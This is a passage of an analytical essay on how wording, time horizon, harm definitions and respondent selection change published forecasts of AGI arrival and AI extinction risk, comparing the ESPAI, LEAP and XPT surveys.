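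LEAP avoided this problem in 2026 by asking separately whether AGI would arrive at all, but its dates still came from the fixed-probabilities form. If that form also halved the waiting time here, as it did for HLMI, the fixed-years equivalent of LEAP's 2050 would be about 2074. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for a different question and panel, but comparing the 2050 date directly with one from a fixed-years survey would be unwise.

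Nobody knows which form is more accurate. Fixed-years questions make it easy to express doubt that something will ever happen, but they also suggest dates to respondents, which fixed-probabilities questions don't. Given that uncertainty, it is reasonable for Grace and colleagues to combine the two, although 2047 on its own doesn't show how far apart the groups were.

### A share of votes is not a probability

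Both ESPAI forms asked respondents for a point on their own probability curve. One of LEAP's first questions, in summer 2025, did not, and its published answer was wrong for several weeks as a result.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the first version of the report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The report contrasted the 23% with predictions by the heads of AI companies, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

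The panellists predicted what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made. They did not estimate the probability of each scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes doesn't reveal a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. In the same way, an expert who felt certain that the panel would split 28, 49 and 23 would give "rapid" no chance of being the most popular choice.

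The relation between the two numbers is easy to write down. Let p be an expert's probability that progress really is rapid, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share that would choose it anyway if it isn't. Then:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Take an expert with p = 23% who expects 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress and 20% to see it where it hasn't happened. The expected share is 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. Working backwards from an answer of 23%, the expert's actual probability could be almost anything:

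| Choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Choose "rapid" if it isn't | Probability behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

Only the first row assumes a panel that never makes mistakes. The scenarios cover novels, robots, research and driving all at once, so some people will very likely disagree in 2030, even if they have watched the same events.

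In a further analysis, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal found that the report had mixed up three quantities. The main text gave the chance that progress would be rapid, a footnote described the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the panellists had been asked for the share of votes. Titotal argued that if the people who wrote the report could confuse these, many respondents probably did too. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. David Mathers, one of the panel's forecasters, admitted misreading it.

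The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report by early December 2025. The report now describes the average expert as predicting that 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question, but it doesn't show how each respondent understood the question. The 23% may be a mixture of vote shares and ordinary probabilities in unknown proportions.

(Confusingly, the same report contains another 23%. It is the share of experts whose own median forecast has AI scoring at least 90% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. That figure counts what experts believe now and involves no prediction about a future vote.)

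### Why ask about the panel at all?

The question asked forecasters to predict a later panel's votes because votes can be counted. People in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, and then nobody could mark a direct forecast right or wrong. Letting a later panel's opinion settle a forecast is called intersubjective resolution. Murphy, the report's lead author, defended it because it lets researchers reward accuracy. Forecasters have a reason to think harder when their money or reputation is at stake.

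Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, gave titotal a second argument. Suppose a panellist, Bob, will say "rapid" in 2030 whatever happens. His verdict is then worthless, but his prediction of what the other experts will say may still be useful, and researchers can score it. Titotal agreed that scoring is valuable but doubted that a single answer could separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognise it, or because they think the panel will vote at random.

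Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The share will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption might reasonably write 100%, the likelier outcome, and Bouchard found it unclear what such a person should answer. The best answer depends on the scoring. Under squared error, which LEAP used, it is the average of the possible shares, here 51%. This equals the probability of an eruption because volcanologists will agree on whether one happened. The defence of LEAP's original wording works when experts will agree on the outcome, but AI progress by 2030 is unlikely to be so clear.

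When the panel might disagree, the scoring rule discourages experts from reporting their probability. The expert in the earlier calculation expects a squared error of about 0.104 from answering 23%, and about 0.087 from answering 36%. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long survey, but those who do will move further from the number that readers want.

Titotal suggested also asking for the expert's own probability, even though nobody can score it, and asking separately how the panel would vote if progress were rapid. Those answers would give p and a directly. Karger replied that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence and didn't depend on this question. Titotal agreed that the error didn't undermine the rest, but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general. People who want to know whether AI will transform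 the world by 2030 would naturally look at this one.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a better form for its AGI question in 2026. Whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists is a yes-or-no event, so the median answer of 80% really is a probability, and a later vote can still settle it. It does include some doubt about the panel. Imagine an expert who answers 80% and thinks the majority has a 10% chance of being wrong either way:

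0.80 = 0.90 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p), so p = 0.875

This expert's probability that AGI itself arrives would be about 88%. The eight-point adjustment is small compared with the table's range of 4% to 46%, and it would be close to zero if the panel is unlikely to misjudge something as conspicuous as AGI.

Comparing the LEAP experts' 23% with economists' 14% could also mislead. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reported that economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario and 47% to the moderate one. The 23% came from a different group and was a predicted vote share, so the lower figure is not evidence that experts became more sceptical.

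### Three scenarios and no stagnation

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the "slow" progress scenario included AI that handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, makes songs as good as a major label's, and runs household robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes. No scenario described AI that barely improves. Bouchard thought this could anchor respondents, because a demanding lowest option makes the higher ones look more normal.

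Murphy replied that respondents had to pick the best match, so anything below the slow scenario would count as slow. More scenarios would also have made a long survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. The first point means the 28% for "slow" includes stagnation, but it doesn't address anchoring, which would affect how people divide their answers among the options they see.

People disagreed widely about how demanding the slow scenario was. Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000, while according to Murphy some panellists thought AI had already reached it. The programming requirement now looks modest. In May 2026 METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks about three hours long with 80% success, and the scenario requires success on only about half of the eight-hour jobs. Robots may take longer.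 Bouchard cited a Metaculus median of mid-2032 for a reliable household robot, although that question had stricter conditions. If some parts of a scenario arrive years before others, panellists in 2030 will have to decide which parts count most, and their votes will be harder to predict.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, doubted that the scenarios had distorted the answers much. Tereick argued that respondents would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had found it wildly ambitious. Bouchard replied that the low figure could itself result from the anchoring, and that people could also have cited a high figure as proof that respondents had seen past the framing. Bouchard's logic is right, because the answers to one version of a question can't show what a different version would have produced. For example, nobody could have discovered the 17-year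 gap in ESPAI from the fixed-years answers alone.

Murphy said in November 2025 that LEAP was running tests of framing and would share the results. The institute's post on its spring 2026 round doesn't report any. For the scenario question, a useful test would give half the panel a fourth option in which AI hardly improves on 2025. If only the share for "slow" fell, omitting that option had done little to distort the results. If the share for "rapid" fell as well, the omission had been inflating it.

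## How much does a catastrophe probability depend on wording?

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI leading to something as bad as human extinction at either 5% or 10%, depending on which of four questions they answered. Wording affected these probabilities much less than it affected the forecast dates. But when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, the same group of people put the chance of human extinction at 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another.

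### ESPAI's four questions

Grace and colleagues put one of the four questions to all respondents. In it, they asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and to say how good or bad its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

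The survey software then gave each respondent one of three further questions at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods prints all three. Each asked for the probability of the same harm, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the differences were in the cause and the deadline:

- **General:** "future AI advances" cause the harm.
- **Loss of control:** "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it.
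- **100 years:** "future AI advances" cause it "within the next 100 years".

| Question | Answers | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last three shares as "greater than" 10% in one passage and "at least" 10% in others. Only "at least" fits the data. If 51% of people had answered the loss-of-control question with more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%, but it was 10%. The difference matters because many people choose exactly 10%.

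Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Others include a war fought with AI weapons, or a terrorist group using AI to design a virus. Answers to the loss-of-control question should therefore have been no higher than answers to the general one, but they were. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. A specific story can seem more probable than the broader category that contains it, because the story is easier to imagine. Alternatively, some respondents may have focused on how likely people are to lose control, without fully allowing for the chance that this wouldn't lead to extinction or disempowerment.

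Each person saw only one of the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. A gap of four percentage points between groups of this size would appear by chance about one time in ten. But the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when roughly 150 people answered each version, so the effect is probably real.

The difference is also smaller than the medians suggest. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. If 47% of a group answer 10% or more, the median is 5%, but if 51% do, it is 10%. So a difference of four percentage points in the share of people giving high answers was enough to double the median.

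Answers to the "extremely bad" question should also have been higher than answers to the general question, because extinction was only one example of an extremely bad outcome and respondents could assume that HLMI would exist. Instead, the share answering at least 10% was nine percentage points lower, too large a difference to be chance. The most likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. People tend to give some probability to each alternative they see listed, and the general question listed none. Some respondents may also think that humanity could lose its power to AI and still live well, and so not count disempowerment as extremely bad.

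Only the 100-year question behaved as logic requires, with a share six points below the general question's.

AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, whichever question is used. The four medians for 2023 support this, and the equivalent medians from 2016 and 2022 were also at least 5%. However, Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which other researchers gave a nearly identical list of outcomes to 524 people who had published at two of the same conferences, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

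### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

All four ESPAI questions asked for a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute also tried another way of asking in the public survey that accompanied its 2022 tournament, the XPT. According to Bridget Williams, the 912 respondents were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. They first gave percentages, as the tournament's forecasters had done. Their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%).

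The researchers then went back to the same people with a different format. They showed them ten events with known probabilities, including these:

- a fair coin lands on tails: 1 in 2
- a person dies from a lightning strike at some point in their life: 1 in 300,000
- a random newborn becomes president of the United States: 1 in 10 million

When respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X", the median for extinction by 2100 was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. A government using cost-benefit analysis would reach opposite conclusions from the two answers.

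Ezra Karger, who led the XPT, discussed the result in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When his team removed the rarest examples from the list in follow-up work, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger was unsure whether these people were poor at judging small probabilities or just wanted to say that the risk is very low and used the lowest number available.

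The experiment changed three things at once by switching from percentages to odds, adding examples of rare events, and asking respondents the same question again. People who are asked again and shown a list of rare events may reasonably suspect that their first answer was too high. To separate these causes, researchers could give one new group percentages with the rare examples, and another group odds with everyday examples such as the roll of a die.

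The odds format may explain a little of the difference. People generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), so someone who wants to express mild worry might pick a lower probability when answering in odds. That could hardly account for a factor of 600,000, so the examples are the more likely cause. The same paper advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators because people find this hard, and the list of examples required respondents to make such comparisons.

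### Which answer is closer to what people believe?

Percentages probably make small risks look bigger. A person who believes the chance is one in a million can easily err upwards but not far downwards, because no probability is below zero. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect and adds that people avoid answers close to 0% or 100%, a habit that can carry over into group averages. A forum comment on the XPT, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, similarly argues that someone whose true probability is 0.000001% is much more likely to write 0.001% than the other way round, since hardly anyone has experience with events that rare.

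Karger gave an example from a *New York Times* podcast. The hosts asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger remembered it, Khan said she had to be an optimist, and then estimated about 15%. Many people who work on AI risk would consider that high.

AI Impacts doubts that ESPAI's 5% comes from people who believe the chance is minuscule. Someone who believes in a 0.0001% chance and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all those answers stood for minuscule probabilities. If 5% were a mistake that careful thought corrects, researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines should give lower numbers than the rest, but they give similar or somewhat higher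 ones.

The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the public's median for extinction from all causes was also 5%, and the same people later wrote 1 in 15 million. If the later answer was their real belief, they had made the mistake that AI Impacts finds hard to imagine. The argument from reflection is better but incomplete, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

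The odds answers are no more convincing as beliefs. Someone who has heard that AI experts see a 3% chance of extinction, and thinks there is just a 1% chance that they are right, should put the probability at 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003 or higher. That is about 1 in 3,300, which is 9,000 times higher than 1 in 30 million. To stand by 1 in 30 million, a person would have to be almost certain that the experts are wrong. Most respondents probably had no number in mind and were looking for a way to say "very unlikely", which came out as 2% on a percentage scale and 1 in 30 million next to lightning strikes and presidents, so neither figure should carry much weight.

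Nobody knows whether experts would react the same way. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the odds format on them or on superforecasters. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' subject knowledge and mathematical training may protect them, but say a similar effect might still apply. They count sensitivity to framing as evidence against the accuracy of their respondents' forecasts. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is somewhat reassuring because it shows that at least some of them were thinking in fractions of a percent. Even a much weaker effect would matter. If the odds format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

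A LEAP co-author replied to Bouchard that the gap is a problem with measuring low probabilities, not with framing in general. The distinction is fair, since the odds experiment gives little reason to expect a similarly large drop in a 40% forecast for some technical milestone. But it doesn't make extinction forecasts more reliable, because the dispute there is about the low end of the scale.

Researchers can test which question format works better for rare events whose frequency is known. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely a person in the US is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The lightning example made the estimate higher and more accurate, so examples of rare events don't always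 lower people's answers. One guess is weak evidence, but Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment of the same kind, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce better forecasts than others. It is harder to test whether a method that works for bee stings also works for an event that has never happened.

### Harm, condition and period

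Even a perfectly measured probability means little unless readers know what harm it refers to, what the forecaster was told to assume, and how much time the forecast covers.

News reports often describe the ESPAI result as a 5% chance of human extinction, but none of the four questions asked about extinction alone. A researcher who sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance that people survive under the permanent control of machines would answer 5% to the general question. AI Impacts acknowledges that the survey can't separate the two, and that some respondents wrote about risks other than extinction when invited to comment. Literal extinction could account for only a small share of the 5%.

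The XPT did separate two harms. It asked about extinction and also about a catastrophe in which at least 10% of humanity dies within five years. For all causes together, by 2100, the medians were:

| Group | Extinction | At least 10% of humanity dead |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 9% |

Asking about the lesser catastrophe instead of extinction multiplies the experts' probability estimate by about three and the superforecasters' by nine. The apparent disagreement between the groups shrinks from a factor of six to a factor of about two.

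The "extremely bad" question asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, and the other three did not. Multiplying by the probability that the assumption holds gives an unconditional estimate, as with LEAP's AGI dates. Ignoring disasters caused by weaker systems, a 5% chance of disaster once advanced AI exists becomes 4% for a forecaster who gives such AI an 80% chance of arriving by the deadline, and 0.5% for one who gives it 10%. So the more a forecaster doubts that the technology is coming, the more the assumption changes their estimate.

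Conditions about how people respond to the risk can make a bigger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on the subject. It asked about existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded", and the median answer was 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. People who attend such a talk are probably more worried than average, so the wording can't take credit for the whole difference from ESPAI's 5%. But "unimpeded" rules out regulation, a pause, or a company that decides to stop. Suppose a person sees a 50% chance of disaster if nobody intervenes, a 5% chance if somebody does, and a 20% chance that nobody will:

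0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 5% = 14%

This person could truthfully tell one interviewer 50% and another 14%.

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers a decade, the XPT's figures run to 2100, and ESPAI's general question has no deadline. How much a longer period raises the probability depends on when the forecaster expects the danger to arise.

### Converting a decade into a century

The usual way to compare such figures is to assume a constant rate, which means that each decade carries the same risk for as long as humanity survives. Surviving a century then means surviving ten decades in a row:

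risk per century = 1 − (1 − risk per decade)^10

A risk of 10% per decade leaves a 90% chance of surviving each decade. The chance of surviving all ten decades of a century is 0.90^10, or 35%, so the risk per century is 65%. Conversely, a risk of 5% per century corresponds to 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5% per decade.

| Forecast | As stated | Per decade | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% in a decade | above 10% | above 65% |
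| ESPAI, 100-year question | 5% in 100 years | 0.5% | 5% |
| XPT superforecasters, AI only | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Anyone who compares the numbers as stated will think that Hubinger is about twice as worried as the median AI researcher. At a constant rate the factor is about 20. (The harm also differs, because the ESPAI question includes disempowerment, so a comparison of extinction alone would show an even larger gap.)

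A constant rate is a poor assumption for AI, though it suits dangers like asteroid impacts, which are about as likely in one decade as in the next. AI systems that could kill everybody may not exist yet, so a forecaster who expects them in 2060 would put almost no risk in the 2030s and a lot in the decades after 2060. The risk might later fall if people learn to control them.

Forecasters are also unsure which kind of world they live in. Someone might be 90% confident that advanced AI will be controllable, but think that if it isn't, it will kill everyone within ten years. They would put the risk for the first decade at 10%. Surviving that decade would show that AI is controllable, so their risk for the whole century would also be 10%. The formula would have given 65%.

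ESPAI respondents evidently didn't assume a constant rate either. At a constant rate, any risk becomes nearly certain over a long enough period, so a researcher who gives 5% for the next 100 years should give almost 100% when there is no deadline. The median answer was 5% with and without the deadline. Either most researchers think the danger will be largely over within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

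Another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger described in the same interview, gives more direct evidence. Its 22 participants, some very concerned about AI and others sceptical, spent 50 to 100 hours on the question. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of harms, including the loss of at least half the human population together with a large fall in wellbeing. For that question, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

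The two groups' probabilities differed by a factor of 250, but the disagreement almost disappeared when the question covered a wider set of harms and a period of 1,000 years. If the yearly risk had been constant, the concerned group's 25% would have grown to about 98% over that period, and the sceptics' 0.1% to 1.3%. The concerned group expected most of the danger in this century, while the sceptics expected nearly all of it later. (Some of the sceptics' increase comes from the wider set of harms, but the interview doesn't include a figure for how much.) Doubts about the technology can't explain the difference, since the two groups gave probabilities of 88% and 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

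The table of converted figures is therefore useful mainly as a warning against comparing the raw ones.

### What "somewhat likely" can mean

Polls of the general public seldom ask for a probability, and some don't even mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked Americans and Dutch people to name, in their own words, the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI, according to Rethink Priorities (2024). An open question like this records the risks people already have in mind, because there is no list from which they could pick one they had never heard of. But the 7% doesn't measure how many Americans think AI could cause extinction, since someone who lists nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic may still consider AI a serious threat in fourth place.

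Polls often name a danger and offer a few phrases to describe its likelihood, such as "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" and "not at all likely". Reports then add together the percentages for the top two. In an invented poll on whether AI will cause human extinction, 10% of people choose "very likely", 30% "somewhat likely", 35% "not very likely" and 25% "not at all likely". The headline would be that 40% of the public think AI is likely to wipe out humanity.

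The probabilities behind those answers could be almost anything. Someone might call a 10% chance of extinction "somewhat likely" because it is alarmingly high for such an event, while someone else would use the phrase only for chances of around 60%. If the phrases stand for the ranges below, the average probability in this poll lies anywhere between 9% and 35%:

- very likely: 60% to 95%
- somewhat likely: 10% to 60%
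- not very likely: 1% to 20%
- not at all likely: 0% to 1%

The median respondent in the poll chose "not very likely", which covers both the superforecasters' 1% for extinction from all causes and Lina Khan's 15%. The 40% in the headline is a share of people, and reading it as a probability repeats a mistake in the first version of the LEAP report.

ESPAI avoided some of this ambiguity in its questions about the traits and behaviour of future AI systems by printing numbers next to the phrases. "Very unlikely" meant below 10%, "unlikely" meant 10% to 40%, and "likely" started at 60%. On the general extinction question, 47% of researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, so on this scale the other 53% considered it "very unlikely". A newspaper could accurately report either that most AI researchers think such a disaster very unlikely or that nearly half of them see at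 least a 10% chance of it.

The word "plausible" causes similar trouble. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Anyone who sees a 2% chance could reasonably call it plausible, yet 64% disagreed. In ESPAI, which had different respondents, a majority gave at least 5% to outcomes worse than most people's idea of a nuclear war. Many researchers may not call a 5% chance plausible, which would explain the apparent contradiction between the two surveys.

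Questions about "concern" mix probability with severity. ESPAI respondents rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, but Grace and colleagues noted that the ratings could not show whether people found a scenario especially likely or especially disastrous. This matters more than usual for extinction, because a person can be extremely concerned about a 1 in 1,000 chance of it.

Phrases also lose information that good forecasters have. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) used data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament to show that rounding numerical probabilities into broad verbal categories made forecasts less accurate. The public's numbers on extinction are much less stable than those forecasts, so a pollster who asked for percentages might gain little. Verbal polls are better suited to measuring change. If the share of people who answer "somewhat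 likely" rises from 30% to 40% in a year, with the same wording and the same kind of sample, worry about AI has probably grown, even though nobody can tell what probabilities the respondents had in mind.

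## How much does it matter whose forecasts are counted?

The 2023 ESPAI results come from 2,778 people, about 15% of the AI researchers invited. Other published forecasts come from superforecasters, specialists in catastrophic risk, volunteers, or people quoted by journalists. Asking a different group often shifts the forecast date of human-level AI by ten or twenty years, and it can change the estimated probability of extinction by a factor of ten.

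### Who answered ESPAI

The ESPAI team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six venues: the leading machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of roughly 21,800 authors, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes an initial trial in which the team offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and no payment to another 1,003. The group offered payment responded much more often, so the team then made everyone eligible for $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

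A list of authors defines "expert" clearly and in a way outsiders can check, but it leaves out people who have stopped publishing and people at companies that keep their research private, some of whom may know the most about the newest systems.

The 2022 survey went to only half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four venues. The added venues could have caused the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between the surveys. Grace and colleagues checked by comparing 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. The two groups' 50% dates were three months apart for HLMI and six years apart for full automation of labor (FAOL), compared with a 48-year drop in the FAOL date between the surveys. The new venues therefore explain almost none of the change.

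Where respondents had studied mattered more. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The gap had been much wider in 2016, when respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those educated in North America in 74. On the extinction question in 2023, the median was 10% for the Asian group and 5% for both the North American and European groups. Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern, but it means a survey of one region's researchers could easily have produced a different headline.

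Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference to the risk figures. This is true of citations, since 59% of respondents with over 1,000 citations gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Experience made somewhat more difference. The share was 54% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51% among those with ten and 48% among those with twenty. Because the last share is below half, the median for that group is under 5%, and the claim that "the median AI researcher sees a 5% chance" holds for the whole sample but not for its most experienced members. Even so, their share is only ten percentage points lower than that of all respondents.

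### Did worried researchers select themselves?

Critics of ESPAI suspect that people who worry about AI are more willing to take a 15-minute survey about its future. If so, the 5% figure reflects the views of the worried part of the profession.

AI Impacts replies that most people did not know what they were opting into. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Some recipients may have recognised the researchers' names or followed a link to an earlier survey. But in 2022 the team tried different combinations of logos on the invitation, including the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about extinction, and the response rate was 8% to 9% with each combination.

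Few people left the 2023 survey once they saw the questions. Of the 3,270 who opened it, 492 answered nothing, but extinction did not come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

The team also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average author, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics were not significantly associated with people's answers.

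The strongest point in the reply is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey because of an interest in AI risk.

A calculation gives further support. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about those impacts "a great deal". Suppose every one of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and remove them all. The share of respondents at 5% or above falls from 57.8% to:

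(57.8 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) = 53%

The median would still be at least 5%, so a small group of enthusiasts cannot be responsible for it.

A slight difference between all the people who reply and all those who don't would be harder to detect, and it could be enough. Let x be the share of non-respondents who would have given 5% or more. The median for everyone invited drops below 5% if:

0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × x < 50%, so x < 49%

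That is only nine percentage points lower than among the respondents. Comparing job types and citation counts can't rule out such a gap, since two researchers with the same job and the same citations may still feel differently about the survey. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention going to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to measure how much such views affect who responds, but their answers show that some people decline because of them.

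The exact median is less secure than AI Impacts suggests, because so many answers are close to 5%. But about 1,560 people who had recently published at leading venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That is too many to call the worry a fringe opinion, even if every non-respondent thought the risk was zero.

### Does thinking about the risk raise the estimate?

On the extinction question, Grace and colleagues found a median of 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. But the first group may have thought more about the issue because they were already worried.

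The same paper also contains a much larger difference between the groups that is probably a mistake. It reports that 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought more about the issue put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought less. Those percentages make about 1,000 people. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030 people, gave 10% or more. That would leave only about 30 among the 970 who had thought about the issue a moderate amount. Another table in the paper puts the median at 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The 9% and 5% medians are safer to quote.

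### Two surveys of the same profession

A larger survey of AI researchers led to nearly the opposite headline. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers, "our survey suggests not".

AI Impacts points out that this survey had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. Those are real weaknesses, but the two headlines are compatible, and the researchers in both surveys may well hold the same views. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction can still worry most about misinformation, which seems far more likely. In ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario.

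*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Three years earlier, 35% of ESPAI respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The profession may have changed its mind after the events of 2026, but these two results alone don't establish that it did.

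Self-selection could also produce a rise of that size. Suppose that 35% of researchers still want to slow down, and that they are twice as likely to answer a survey on the subject as everyone else. Their share of the answers would be:

(2 × 35) / (2 × 35 + 65) = 52%

There is no evidence that this happened. But Sandle takes the result as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, and that inference depends on whom the researchers invited and how many replied. A policy paper that quotes "more than half of those questioned" should report both.

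### The same question put to different groups

The XPT is the best evidence on how much the choice of group matters, because all of its participants forecast the same event with the same deadline. Grace and colleagues give the medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with intervals for the sampling error:

| Group | People | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
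| Nuclear and biorisk experts | 59, with the AI experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 59, with the nuclear and biorisk experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The general existential-risk experts' median is 12.5 times the superforecasters'. Wording cannot explain this gap, since every group had the same question, and neither can sampling error, since the two intervals do not overlap. The intervals for the three kinds of expert overlap too much to conclude from the XPT that specialists in existential risk are more worried than specialists in AI.

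A common explanation for the experts' higher numbers, which probably accounts for some of the gap, is that people who study AI risk chose that career because they were already worried. But the nuclear and biorisk experts did not choose AI as their subject, and their median was still five times the superforecasters'. They may share a general inclination to take catastrophes seriously. Superforecasters were selected for their accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy, and they may have approached a question about 2100 the same way.

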